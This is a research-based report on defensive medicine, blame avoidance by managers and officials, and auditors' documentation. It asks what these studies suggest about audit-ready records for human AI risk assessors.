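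This method assumes that the two groups would have shown the same gap if both or neither had been able to sue. The result would be wrong if, for instance, seriously ill service members tended to go to civilian hospitals and seriously ill dependants did not. Frakes and Gruber therefore also studied what happened when the military closed a series of base hospitals. The closures moved many service members from a place where they could not sue to one where they could, for reasons unrelated to how ill they were. With both methods, they found that immunity reduced inpatient care by about 5 per cent.

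Most of the difference arose during diagnosis. Patients who could not sue received 22 per cent less diagnostic testing. According to the trade publication RevCycleIntelligence, the effect was also stronger in states that did not cap damages for harms such as pain and suffering. Doctors in those states have more to lose from a lawsuit, so the effect should be stronger there if fear of lawsuits is the cause.

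Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to the patients who received less care. They looked at deaths over several periods, hospital readmissions and other outcomes. If the additional tests had been very valuable, some of the benefit should have appeared in these measures. But service members are healthier than most people, and a missed diagnosis may take years to do damage, so a small benefit could easily go undetected.

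The NBER summary quotes the researchers as calling fear of litigation "a key determinant" of how US doctors treat patients. Their published article uses the weaker phrase "suggestive evidence", and *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview, describes the effect on national spending as limited. The weaker wording fits a 5 per cent effect better. Military doctors are also more likely than other US doctors to earn a salary, so the effect could be larger or smaller among doctors who earn money from each test.

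### Why 93 per cent and 5 per cent can both be true

The Pennsylvania survey counted doctors who said they practised defensive medicine, while the military study measured how much care patients received. Suppose 93 of every 100 doctors practise defensive medicine, but each does so with only one patient in twenty and adds 20 per cent to that patient's bill. Total spending rises by 0.93 × 0.05 × 0.20, or just under 1 per cent. So nearly every doctor could answer yes to the survey even if defensive medicine made up very little of the care they gave.

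Mixed motives widen the difference between how much defensive care doctors report and how much liability changes what they do. A review also called *Defensive Medicine* cites an estimate that 2.9 per cent of inpatient costs are purely defensive and another 10.1 per cent partly so. A doctor who orders a scan partly to reassure a patient and partly to protect herself might report it as defensive in a survey, but might also order it for a patient who could not sue.

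Immunity also removes only the threat of a lawsuit. A doctor on a military base can still worry about a complaint, her superior's opinion or her reputation. Yılmaz Başer and colleagues cite a review of European research in which definitions of defensive medicine covered criticism and complaints as well as lawsuits. Tests that doctors order to avoid criticism or complaints count as defensive under those definitions, but immunity from lawsuits might not reduce them.

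Spending figures are a particularly poor measure of defensive paperwork. If a doctor spends twenty minutes on notes to protect herself, the patient's bill may not change. She has less time for other work, perhaps for another patient, but a study of inpatient spending would not measure that loss.

### When states made it harder to sue

Texas in 2003, and Georgia and South Carolina in 2005, passed laws that strongly protect emergency doctors by requiring patients who sue them to prove gross negligence. The researcher Daniel Waxman told Physician's Weekly that this means showing the doctor knew an action would probably cause serious injury and took it anyway. Merely failing to order a scan would rarely meet that standard.

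In *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care*, Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues (2014) tested whether the new laws changed what doctors did. Emergency departments seemed a likely place to find an effect, since doctors there have little information about their patients and plenty of equipment. The researchers compared the three states with their neighbours between 1997 and 2011, using a 5 per cent random sample of patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. According to California Healthline, they examined 3.8 million claims from 1,166 hospitals.

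For each state, Waxman and colleagues looked at how often doctors ordered CT or MRI scans, how often doctors admitted patients, and the average charge per visit. In eight of the nine comparisons, they detected no reduction that they could attribute to the law. The exception was the average charge in Georgia, which fell by 3.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.9 to 6.2). Even if the laws had no effect, nine independent tests would have a 37 per cent chance of producing at least one interval that excluded zero. The Georgia result is therefore weak evidence of an effect, though it is compatible with the 5 per cent found in military hospitals.

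Research on other legal reforms is just as divided. Lorenc and colleagues cite a systematic review in which about half the studies linked reform to lower health spending and the other half found no significant effect. *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates* also describes the results as inconsistent and dependent on how researchers measure legal risk.

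Counting malpractice claims can give a stronger result than comparing laws. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* reports that emergency departments admitted more of these patients where and when claims were more common. But both claims and admissions fell between 2008 and 2017, so other changes over that period could explain part of the link.

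Doctors may not feel much safer under a law that still lets patients sue. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025), a study of explainable AI (XAI), cites earlier research in which doctors misjudged their legal risk and did not revise their view of it when policies changed. If AI risk assessors are similar, a legal safe harbour might not change their behaviour unless they know about and trust it.

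Defensive habits can also outlast their original purpose. *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, a survey of US neurosurgeons, found that 72 per cent ordered scans solely to protect themselves. It argues that such scans gradually become standard practice, as MRI has for back pain. A doctor who then skips the scan departs from what her colleagues do, whatever the law requires. But habit cannot be the whole explanation, because the military results suggest that doctors on the same bases treated patients differently depending on whether those patients could sue.

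The patients differed too. Waxman and colleagues studied mostly older people in emergency departments, while Frakes and Gruber studied inpatients, including active-duty service members who were unusually healthy. Together, the two studies suggest that removing lawsuits completely has a modest effect and that making them much harder to win has little or no effect.

### Defensive notes in Europe and Türkiye

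Most of the research on spending comes from the United States, where many doctors buy their own malpractice insurance. Lorenc and colleagues reviewed 17 interview studies. Only one was American, seven were from the UK, and others were from countries including Denmark and Switzerland. Ten were about childbirth, where a mistake can cause lifelong injury and lead to a large compensation award.

Clinicians mentioned writing more documentation more often than any other change. They struggled to name treatments they gave for defensive reasons, apart from caesarean sections, but could easily give examples of defensive documentation. Danish general practitioners described listing at length all the signs of illness that a patient did not have. A midwife in New Zealand spoke of writing "screeds and screeds to cover yourself". Government quality checks and performance targets also required paperwork,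 so lawyers were not the only cause.

The clinicians' fear often had little to do with their own experience. Few mentioned a lawsuit or complaint against them. Every general practitioner in the Danish study had been involved in a complaint, yet complaints did not seem to have changed their practice much, perhaps because the doctors considered most complaints unjustified. Fear influenced clinicians more when they felt that their colleagues or employers would not support them. Similarly, fear could influence a hiring reviewer more if she feels her manager would not support her, even if no inspector ever opens her file.

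Some clinicians rejected the idea of defensive medicine. One in the Swiss study called it a "scarecrow", and participants there thought that low compensation awards and restrictions on legal fees limited it. Danish doctors said they feared overlooking something that would harm a patient, whether or not anyone complained. This fear is hard to separate from fear of blame. A reviewer who runs another test may not know whether she is more afraid of harming older applicants or of an inspector.

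Clinicians said documentation took time away from patients, especially from emotional support. A few said thinking about complaints had led them to explain treatments better and reflect more on their work. People with strong opinions on this subject may be more willing to be interviewed, so the studies cannot show which experience is more common.

Between April and June 2026, Yılmaz Başer and colleagues surveyed 128 emergency specialists in Türkiye about how malpractice concerns affected their work. They measured defensive documentation by asking about medical records, which the Israeli survey did not include among its forms of assurance behaviour.

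| Defensive behaviour | Israeli specialists, 2008 | Turkish emergency doctors, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More imaging | No separate figure | 87.5% |
| More detailed records | No figure | 85.9% |
| More tests | 59% | 72.7% |
| More referrals or consultations | 50% | 68.8% |
| Unnecessary hospital admissions | 30% | 35.2% |
| Avoiding certain procedures or risky treatments | 17% | 24.2% |

In the table, keeping fuller records was almost as common as ordering extra imaging, so a survey without a question about records can miss one of the most common defensive behaviours. The table cannot show that Turkish doctors are more defensive than Israeli ones, because the questions and specialties differed.

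Doctors who were more anxious about malpractice reported more assurance behaviour (correlation 0.38), but the link with avoidance was weak (0.14) and could be due to chance. Emergency doctors usually cannot choose their patients, which may explain the difference. An AI risk assessor who has to review whatever the product team sends her is in a similar position, except that she can refuse approval.

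Colleagues' lawsuits seemed to affect doctors' decisions a great deal. Only 16.4 per cent of the Turkish doctors had faced a lawsuit themselves, but 78.1 per cent had a colleague who had. Among those with such a colleague, 83 per cent had reconsidered at least one medical decision because of possible litigation, compared with 53.6 per cent of the rest. Doctors who had faced a lawsuit were less likely to have reconsidered a decision, but there were only 21 of them.

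The researchers recruited doctors through professional networks, social media and a medical congress, and could not calculate a response rate. Doctors who worry about lawsuits were probably more likely to answer. The scale for assurance behaviour also includes things patients may welcome, such as fuller explanations and more time with the doctor, and detailed notes can help the next doctor. So the survey shows that many doctors believe legal worries make them write more, but it can't show whether the writing made their decisions better or worse.

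### Recording what a doctor did with AI advice

When doctors use AI, the software can store both what they decided and whether they followed its recommendation. Mansi and Riedl interviewed ten US physicians about this kind of software. They showed each physician a picture of an imaginary patient-record system that recommended a drug and dose, then asked what would make the physician more or less confident and what mistakes might happen. They kept the questions broad to avoid steering them towards legal risks.

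The physicians raised legal risks anyway. One worried that if the system recorded a rejected recommendation, a lawyer could ask which guidelines had justified the rejection and how well the physician knew them. Another thought that decisions about AI recommendations should be recorded but did not know how, given the legal risks. Most of the ten said they would disregard the AI whenever it disagreed with them, since following it might expose them to more liability. Its advice would then make no difference in the cases where it might have corrected a mistake.

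*It's still 100% on me* (Mansi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports on 19 interviews. Ten of these appear to be the interviews from 2025, because the participants' labels, their backgrounds and the average interview length match. The newer paper therefore adds nine physicians and does not independently confirm the earlier results.

The physicians compared the AI tool with drug safety warnings in the record systems they already use. A physician has to click to confirm that she has read such a warning, and the click becomes part of the medical record. The physicians didn't know whether opening an AI recommendation would have the same legal meaning. Mansi and colleagues report that this uncertainty would lead the physicians to avoid using the information.

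The physicians were also wary of reporting mistakes through the tool's feedback feature. One wanted to give feedback that could improve the tool's recommendations, but feared that ticking a feedback box might create evidence for a lawsuit. Another would submit only text already in the medical notes. A third would email the hospital's medical director about an error instead. The hospital would still learn of the error, but an auditor would not find it in the tool's feedback log.

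Yet the physicians wanted some things on record. Almost all said they would ask a trusted colleague about a difficult case and document the answer, because the record could help show that they had followed accepted practice. They preferred records that would clearly support them and avoided records whose legal meaning they could not predict. An AI risk assessor with the same attitude might document every consultation in full but leave out her own doubts.

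The interviewees made these predictions after looking at a picture of a tool that did not exist. The researchers recruited participants through their own networks and referrals, and did not observe anyone using such a system at work. The interviews identify ways recording could change behaviour, but do not estimate how often it would.

### From a doctor's extra test to an assessor's approval

The two large American studies examined what happens when doctors face less liability. Neither varied how much doctors had to document, and doctors on military bases and emergency doctors in Texas all keep medical records. Testing the effect of record-keeping would require varying what doctors must write down while keeping their legal risk the same.

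A change in Chinese law came somewhat closer. In 2002, China's Supreme People's Court shifted the burden of proof in medical cases from patients to hospitals, which should have made good records more valuable to hospitals. *The social justice dilemma of liability allocation in medical damage* links the resulting pressure to defensive medicine in some institutions, but this claim is background to a study of court judgments, not a finding from comparing periods before and after the rule. The rule also changed hospitals' chances of losing a case, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of documentation even with a careful comparison.

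Liability also affects doctors and hiring reviewers differently. In the Turkish survey, 95.1 per cent of doctors named financial liability and compensation as a concern. Under the AI Act, the company pays the fines, so a hiring reviewer has less reason to fear for her own money. She may therefore be less afraid, although the European interviews suggest that isolation at work and stories about other people can sustain fear even when the legal risk is low.

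An unnecessary medical test usually affects one patient, and the doctor rarely pays for it, whereas approving a hiring tool can affect thousands of applicants at once. Refusing approval is closer to avoidance behaviour, and the medical evidence on that is much more limited. Frakes and Gruber studied people already in hospital, so their results show little about patients whom doctors might have turned away.

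Extra testing may also be more useful for AI than it was in military hospitals, where doctors chose among established tests and ordering fewer did no measurable harm. The hiring reviewer has too little data on older applicants to tell a real age gap from chance. If fear of an inspector makes her collect more data, applicants may benefit even though she did it to protect herself.

There is some evidence from medicine that assurance behaviour protects the person who does it. The review *Defensive Medicine* describes a study in which doctors whose patients' hospital stays cost $39,379 on average had a 0.3 per cent annual risk of a claim, compared with 1.5 per cent for those whose patients' stays cost $19,725. But the additional care may have prevented some injuries, and the two groups of doctors may have differed in other ways. The study also compared doctors by the cost of care, so it does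 not show how much protection a doctor gets from writing longer notes.

Commercial pressure also often works differently in medicine and AI. A hospital that charges for each test can earn more when its doctors are defensive, while an AI company loses revenue when a reviewer delays a launch. As in the earlier threshold example, that pressure and a complete file could together make the reviewer too lax. The medical equivalent would be a doctor who suspects a patient needs a test but skips it because the guideline does not require it, then records that she followed the guideline. Some clinicians in the interviews that Lorenc and colleagues reviewed described guidelines as a "safety net", but neither of the large American studies measured how often doctors used them this way.

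## How often do managers and public officials choose the option that protects them?

AI risk assessors answer mainly to their employers, so their position is closer to a manager's or official's than to a surgeon's. But most research on managers is about blame in general, and very little is about what people write down.

### What 950 managers reported

Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) conducted the largest survey, reported in *C. Y. A* ("cover your ass"), with 950 managers in a large German public administration. Participants first read that decision-makers in organisations "frequently" choose an option that protects themselves over the one that is best for the organisation. They then stated how many of their ten most important decisions in the past twelve months "had a defensive component".

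The average answer was 2.5. Eighty per cent of the managers reported at least one defensive decision, and 17 per cent said at least half of their decisions were defensive.

The wording may have raised these numbers, because telling people that a behaviour is frequent makes it easier to admit. A decision can also have a defensive component without being the worse option overall, so answers to this question do not support the claim in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Play it safe!* (2019) that about a quarter of the decisions were not in the organisation's best interest.

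Some managers also gave examples, 298 of which were about defensive decisions. In 35 per cent of these, the manager wanted to avoid conflict with colleagues or subordinates. One avoided a confrontation by not moving a senior member of staff who was harming the team, and some services then stalled for 16 months. In another 19 per cent, the manager gave in to superiors, for example by hiring a weaker internal candidate over an external one. But one manager described staying with a poor IT supplier because nobody made the effort to find another, which is closer to inertia than to self-protection. So some participants understood defensive decisions more broadly than the researchers defined them.

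Unlike doctors, most of these managers did not see legal consequences as an important reason for defensive decisions. If AI companies are similar, postponing the AI Act will not remove much of the pressure on a hiring reviewer.

### Whether rank and team culture make a difference

Artinger and colleagues found defensive decisions at all six levels of management, with no clear difference between levels, but the data are too limited to rule one out. Only 35 participants came from the top level, so the average there is uncertain by about 0.7 decisions in either direction. Only 723 managers gave their rank, while 227 did not. The main statistical analysis covers 853 managers, so it must include at least 130 whose rank is unknown.

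The researchers also tested two possible causes. One was how a team deals with failure, which they measured with eight statements, including one that a person who makes an error would be "well advised to hide it". The other was whether employees raise problems with their superiors. Managers whose teams dealt with failure constructively reported fewer defensive decisions (correlation −0.31), as did managers who spoke up more (−0.15). Adding both factors to the analysis raised the share of variation explained from 7.7 to 13.3 per cent, which leaves most of the differences between managers unexplained.

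One of the eight survey statements concerns whether a team that detects an error first looks for the person responsible. In a company where teams do this, a file naming an owner for every risk would speed up the search. The survey had no questions about files, so it cannot show whether naming owners makes people more defensive.

Political influence had no measurable effect, although managers mentioned it in 14 per cent of the reasons they gave for defensive decisions. Artinger and colleagues suspect that managers use politics as a scapegoat. The article's text and table give opposite results for age and experience, perhaps because the survey coded the answers in reverse, so those findings are hard to use.

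### How far to trust managers' own accounts

The researchers consider 2.5 a conservative estimate, since people dislike admitting such things even in an anonymous survey. The figure could also be low because managers received the invitation from a superior and were asked to pass it on, and superiors who feared embarrassing answers may not have done so. The researchers estimate that between 1,500 and 2,700 managers received the invitation, and that the response rate was therefore between 35 and 63 per cent.

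Other influences could also have raised it. The invitation said the study might improve how the administration made decisions, which would appeal to managers who were already frustrated. Managers may also misremember decisions that turned out badly, believing they had known better at the time and preferring to say they were protecting themselves than to admit they were wrong.

Managers rated their teams and their own decisions at the same time. Someone unhappy at work might answer both sets of questions negatively, which would produce a correlation even if team culture had no effect. Two of the three researchers also co-founded Simply Rational, a consultancy that would benefit if organisations worried more about defensive decisions, so independent replications are desirable, especially of the press release's claim that preliminary findings from private companies show even higher rates.

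### A scale that measures willingness to take risks

Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues (2021), in *Defensive decision making*, built a questionnaire that does not rely on people to label their own decisions as defensive. Participants rate ten statements from 1 to 7. Five are about avoiding decisions (e.g. "I like to leave risky decisions to others"), and five are about being willing to make them (e.g. having the courage to make a decision that carries some personal risk).

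The researchers developed the scale with two groups of German workers and then used it in a study of 187 employees in the United Kingdom. Participants first rated their psychological safety, the shared belief that a team will not punish people for taking risks or admitting mistakes. They also rated how likely they were to lose their jobs. Six weeks later they completed the new scale. The table shows the correlations.

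| First-wave rating | Avoiding risky decisions | Willingness to make them |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| Job insecurity | 0.20 | −0.18 |

All four links are in the direction that Marx-Fleck and colleagues predicted, but they are small. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for 4 per cent of the variation between people. The researchers set a strict threshold for statistical significance (p below 0.007) because they were testing several predictions at once. In the full analysis, only two of the four links met it, those between safety and willingness and between insecurity and avoidance. The researchers nonetheless treat all four predictions as supported.

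The researchers measured defensive habits only in the second wave, so despite the six-week gap they could not tell whether anyone had become more defensive since the first. They acknowledge that people who avoid decisions may justify this by describing their workplace as unsafe.

None of the scale's ten statements is about choosing an option one believes is worse, which is a more serious problem for the question of audit-ready records. One statement reads "I always check with my management before making decisions". A hiring reviewer who agreed with it would score as more defensive, even if she was only following the company's sign-off procedure. In an earlier test of the scale, people who said they gather all the information they need before deciding also scored slightly higher on avoidance (correlation 0.20). The scale therefore appears to measure some ordinary carefulness along with self-protection.

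### An experiment with imagined teams and leaders

In a later study, *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) presented 315 managers in a large organisation with scenarios where one option served the organisation and another served the decision-maker. They were interested in psychological safety and in authentic leadership, meaning leadership that is honest, fair and consistent.

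*Fending for Yourself in the Workplace* (Tran, Nandula and colleagues, 2025), a university blog summary, reports that when psychological safety was low, about 18 per cent of people made the most defensive choices if their leader was not authentic, compared with 12 per cent if the leader was. Neither factor made a significant difference on its own, and an authentic leader brought no further benefit if people already felt safe.

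Artinger and colleagues describe this as causal evidence. Tran and colleagues are less convinced, because the hypotheses predict only that defensive decisions go together with low safety and poor leadership. But the design matters more than the wording of the hypotheses. If the researchers randomly assigned the team and leader each manager imagined, a difference between the groups shows that the scenario changed the answers, though only for imagined choices, where nobody could lose a promotion.

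The result suggests that an honest manager at an AI company can partly make up for a team's fear of blame. A reviewer who trusts her manager to defend a reasonable decision may approve or block a tool without protecting herself first. The experiment did not vary whether anyone had to keep a record, so it does not show whether keeping one would help or hurt in either kind of team.

### Where the 10.8 per cent comes from

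The same study estimates that defensive decisions cost the organisation opportunities worth 10.8 per cent of its annual revenue. According to Tran and colleagues, managers said that 20 per cent of their own most important decisions in the past year were defensive, and put the figure for their colleagues at 34 per cent. The managers also thought a defensive choice was worth about 70 per cent as much to the organisation as the best one.

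Multiplying the share of defensive decisions by the loss on each one gives a rough total. This is 0.20 × 0.30, or 6 per cent, using the share managers reported for themselves, and 0.34 × 0.30, or 10.2 per cent, using the share they attributed to their colleagues. The published figure is close to the second, so it seems to depend heavily on what managers believe about their colleagues.

Those estimates may be closer to the truth than what managers admit about themselves. They may also be too high, because colleagues don't know what the decision-maker believed. A manager who disagrees with a cautious decision may call it defensive even if the person who made it thought it was right.

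Expressing the loss as a share of revenue also requires an assumption about how much revenue depends on such decisions. The next table repeats the multiplication with different hypothetical shares of revenue.

| Share of decisions that are defensive | Share of revenue that depends on them | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| 34% (colleagues) | All | 10.2% |
| 20% (own) | All | 6% |
| 34% (colleagues) | Half | 5.1% |
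| 20% (own) | One fifth | 1.2% |

Much of an organisation's annual income comes from routine work and decisions made long ago, so the lower rows are at least as plausible as the top one. Nobody compared the estimate with accounts or results. Artinger and colleagues call it a first estimate, and it is best read as the managers' opinion that the losses are large.

An AI company could not adopt the figure unchanged, because lost revenue does not include harm to people outside the company, such as older applicants whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects. A defensive approval might even increase revenue for a while.

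### Wanting to serve the public may not be enough

The earlier arithmetic on blame suggested that an assessor who cares about society's losses as well as her own will stay closer to the right threshold. *The effects of public service motivation, risk propensity and risk perception* (Schäfer, Hirsch and Nitzl, 2022) provides indirect evidence on this. It used a survey of 144 German public financial managers to examine whether people who are more motivated to serve the public make defensive decisions more or less often.

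Motivation had no significant direct relationship with defensive decisions. It was connected to them only through risk propensity, a person's general willingness to take risks. How risky the managers perceived a situation to be also influenced their decisions.

A survey of 144 people will fail to detect a true correlation of 0.1 nearly four times out of five, so this one could easily have missed a modest direct effect. People who want to serve the public may also give its losses less weight than their own when their careers are at stake. Still, the result gives little reason to hope that a company can prevent defensive decisions just by choosing public-spirited assessors. Like the other surveys of managers, this one covered decisions in general, not documentation.

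### Why politicians prefer avoiding blame to earning credit

Political scientists have studied the same motive since the 1980s in politicians, who are more exposed to public anger than most managers. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argues that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. A politician who helps a million people a little and hurts a thousand people badly may therefore lose votes.

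Weaver writes that politicians can avoid blame by keeping an awkward subject off the agenda, finding a scapegoat, passing a decision to somebody else, or joining whichever side is winning. He adds that they sometimes give up discretion, even when using it could have earned them credit. For instance, a minister might tie benefit payments to a formula so that nobody can hold her responsible for each year's increase.

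If a company decides in advance how much its hiring tool's results may differ between age groups, its reviewer can point to that limit instead of defending her own judgment. She can no longer respond to unusual evidence, but a sensible limit may protect applicants as well as her.

Hood, in *The Blame Game*, sorts the ways officeholders and organisations avoid blame into three kinds. *Presentational strategies* change how people see a failure, for example by releasing bad news on a day when journalists are busy. *Agency strategies* change who is responsible. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer describe one in their survey article, in which managers who have already made up their minds hire consultants whom they can blame if the plan fails. *Policy strategies* change what the organisation does, usually by choosing procedures that leave less room for personal judgment, such as checklists.

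Managers and officials can also protect themselves by following the crowd, which can increase risk rather than reduce it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some investors thought an asset was overvalued but bought it because everyone else was buying. Someone reviewing AI risks might likewise have concerns about a practice but approve it because every competitor has adopted it.

All three kinds of strategy can leave traces in an audit-ready record. A summary can describe a bad test result in mild language, an outside report can shift responsibility, and a completed checklist can replace an argument. But each also has honest uses. Consultants sometimes find mistakes, and a checklist can remind a reviewer of a forgotten test.

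Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish anticipatory blame avoidance, which happens before anyone is blamed, from reactive blame avoidance, which happens afterward. Most of an AI risk file is written in the earlier stage, when nobody knows whether there will be any harm to explain.

Experiments with elected officials somewhat support the idea that bad results attract more attention than good ones. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise* reports on research by Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan, who gave elected officials data on how public organisations were performing. The data made the officials more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only when performance was poor. Readers of a written record may therefore blame the people it describes for bad results but give them little reward for good ones.

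### Officials who supervised released offenders

The closest evidence on how recording duties affect public officials comes from the United Kingdom in the late 1990s. In *Risk regulation under pressure*, Hood and Rothstein (2001) studied six areas in which British authorities manage risks, including dangerous dogs, radon gas in homes and pesticide residues in food. In three of the six, including the release of people convicted of sexual offences against children, the authorities faced growing demands to be more open about their work.

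Until the Sex Offenders Act of 1997, the state had no duty to collect systematic information about where sex offenders lived or how dangerous they were. The Act required the police to record their names and addresses. The public could then blame police and probation officers more easily if a registered person offended again, because the authorities had known about him.

According to Hood and Rothstein, the police, probation service and other agencies then began to share more information and make decisions together. This left each agency better informed, and it also meant that no single agency would take all the blame for a tragedy.

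Officials also adopted formal written procedures and checklists for assessing offenders, with the stated purpose of improving decisions, particularly about where to use scarce resources. Many of the officials interviewed added that the checklists limited blame, because they gave staff a "procedural defence" if an offender harmed someone again. The complete file in the earlier arithmetic similarly protects an assessor whether or not her judgment was good.

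Hood and Rothstein report that local police and probation officials tended to make conservative risk assessments to protect themselves, which increased the burden on some local authorities and housing organisations. A few local authorities avoided the risk by refusing to provide public housing for ex-offenders at all, but the risk remained because those people still had to live somewhere.

An AI company can move risk in a similar way. If a reviewer blocks a hiring tool, some customers may buy a less carefully tested one from a competitor. The reviewer's file would show a cautious decision, but job applicants could be worse off.

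The authorities also spent substantial resources keeping the register secret. Secrecy protected them from scrutiny, but there was a reasonable argument for it too. If neighbours knew where an offender lived, they might attack him, and offenders who feared this might hide from the police and support services.

Hood and Rothstein looked at all three areas under pressure and compared several accounts of how organisations respond to demands for openness. In one, organisations simply comply. In another, they absorb the demand in ways that preserve their own purposes, including protection from blame. In a third, they retreat in stages, first resisting, then reorganising without changing their values, and finally accepting new values. The responses varied, but overall they fitted a mixture of the second and third accounts better than simple compliance.

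This study is more relevant to AI risk assessors than the surveys of managers are, because the officials judged how dangerous someone was, made recommendations under uncertainty and left written records. But public concern about child abuse was rising at the same time, so the changes cannot all be attributed to the recording duty. The study also did not measure whether assessments became more accurate or whether fewer children came to harm. The law required officials to record facts about offenders, and the checklists were partly a response to that duty. The study therefore shows that one kind of record can lead people to create another, but it does not show that either made their judgments worse.

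### Professionals who hesitate to use AI tools

Fear of blame also affects whether professionals consult AI systems. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) reports on 16 interviews about medicine, law, journalism and the public sector in the United States, with practitioners and with researchers who had worked closely with them. Participants mentioned lawsuits, the loss of a professional licence and reputational damage as reasons to avoid AI tools. One said that judges might hesitate because a wrong decision could hurt them politically if they later ran for office.

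People can still be blamed for a mistake when someone else pays for it. Some AI suppliers offer to compensate law firms for losses caused by a chatbot's errors, but one participant pointed out that the client still holds the lawyer responsible. A participant from medicine did not want an algorithm's instructions "unless they're going to take the liability away".

Lawyers still use AI to search large document collections, even though missing an important document could have serious legal consequences. They find that it saves time, and their clients pay less. Journalists use similar tools and risk little more than a mild reprimand. Fear of blame is therefore only one consideration, and people may accept the risk if a tool is useful enough. Many participants also avoided AI because they doubted its accuracy, which is not a defensive choice.

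Most of this evidence is about blame in general, but one participant said that an algorithm's mistake is harder to explain than a person's, which others can usually explain by saying, for instance, that someone did not check properly. For the same reason, an AI risk assessor might leave out a test whose result she trusts but cannot explain in writing, and rely instead on a weaker test whose method an auditor will recognise. The interviews cannot show how often that happens, because they covered only 16 people, just two of them from law.

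## Does the paperwork itself change the judgment?

Unlike the study of British officials, an experiment can separate the effect of paperwork from the effect of blame by giving different forms to people who face similar scrutiny. Accounting researchers have run several such experiments with financial auditors, who check whether a company's accounts are accurate and have to document most of their judgments.

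In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies. According to its documentation standard, *AS 1215*, the law requires audit firms to keep their files for at least seven years, "in sufficient detail to support the conclusions reached". These files, called working papers, record the auditor's procedures, evidence and conclusions. An article in the Journal of Accountancy warns that an auditor who performs a necessary test but fails to document it properly has broken professional standards, and that an oral explanation cannot make up for the gap.

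Both the hiring reviewer and an auditor rate uncertain risks, write for someone who will read the file later, and are paid by the company whose product or accounts they judge. *Mitigating the Influence of Motivated Reasoning on Auditor Judgment* (Zhou, 2018) argues that such incentives can lead auditors to favour convenient conclusions over the ones the evidence best supports, and that this is common in practice.

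### Why a vague phrase is easier to defend than a number

An auditor can describe a risk as "somewhat possible" or give it a probability of 10 per cent. Piercey (2009), in *Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment*, used an experiment in an accounting setting to test whether this choice matters when people have a reason to prefer one conclusion. Verbal assessments were more biased than numerical ones, yet people considered the verbal ones easier to justify.

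Piercey's explanation is that people can redefine a phrase after a bad outcome. If the hiring reviewer writes that harm to older applicants is "somewhat possible", the phrase sounds reassuring at launch, but if a court later finds discrimination, she can say she warned about it. She could not reinterpret a figure of 5 per cent this way. One case of harm would not prove the figure wrong, but if she had given it for forty products and ten caused harm, an inspector could see that her estimates were much too low.

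*Somewhat Possible or Substantial Doubt?* (Piercey, 2006), a dissertation on the wording auditors use to reach a preferred conclusion, suggests that documentation requirements have unintended effects when auditors assess risks in words, even though having to set out reasons might be expected to reduce this bias. An auditor who has to justify a phrase can probably stretch its meaning to fit her reasons, so the requirement gives her both a motive and an opportunity for defensive bolstering. *Documentation requirements and quantified versus qualitative audit risk assessments* (Piercey, 2011) also compares risk assessments made in words with those made in numbers.

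Under the AI Act, a provider can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable without using any numbers. The UK government's toolkit, with its percentage bands, leaves less room for this. But numbers can look more precise than the evidence allows. The reviewer's estimate of one in five was partly a guess, so it would be more honest for her to record a range.

### Starting from last year's answers

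Many audit firms give their staff forms that already contain last year's risk ratings and the evidence for them. Bonner and Majors (2025) tested how this affects the accuracy of staff's risk ratings in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy*. Their participants were 111 audit staff with an average of 14 months' experience. Each read about a client's current situation, rated 19 risks from 1 to 5 and wrote down the evidence for each rating. Since the previous year, eight of the risks had increased, six had decreased and five had stayed the same.

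About half the participants received a pre-filled form. The others received a blank one and could look up last year's answers in a separate file. Some participants in each group also read guidance from their firm to get the direction of any change right and not worry about the exact number. According to the guidance, raising a rating when a risk has grown helps the team find errors in the accounts, and lowering one when a risk has shrunk saves time.

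| Form | Guidance | Changed risks rated in the right direction (out of 14) | Unchanged risks given the same rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-filled | No | 7.39 | 4.57 |
| Blank | No | 9.82 | 3.14 |
| Pre-filled | Yes | 9.26 | 4.48 |
| Blank | Yes | 10.11 | 3.89 |

Without the guidance, staff with pre-filled forms got 53 per cent of the changed risks right, compared with 70 per cent for staff with blank forms. An old rating is too low if the risk has grown and too high if it has shrunk, so an AI risk assessor who keeps old ratings could both miss harms and raise false alarms.

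For risks that had not changed, 91 per cent of ratings were correct with pre-filled forms, against 63 per cent without them. If these rates also held for other clients, pre-filled forms would produce more correct ratings overall whenever fewer than about 62 per cent of the risks had changed. Many real clients probably fall below that level. In a Journal of Accountancy discussion of data from real audits, one participant reported that auditors had identified a high percentage of the risks in earlier years and that their strategy had changed little. But overlooking a growing risk, which may cause an auditor to miss a fraud, is a more serious error than needlessly raising a rating, which wastes some hours.

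With the guidance, staff who had pre-filled forms got nearly two more of the changed risks right. Bonner and Majors conclude that the guidance fully removed the harm from pre-filling, which is somewhat stronger than their evidence. The test of whether it helped this group more than the other fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063), even though it was one-tailed, which makes the threshold easier to reach. In an earlier experiment they cite, a general reminder to be sceptical and not to rely on previous audits made no difference.

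All the participants had to document their ratings, and the researchers did not vary how much blame they could expect, so the difference came from the form alone. Bonner and Majors suggest that staff took the old rating as a sign of what their firm would accept, and that keeping it was less work. Pre-filling harmed judgments most among those who thought it acceptable to keep last year's rating when unsure.

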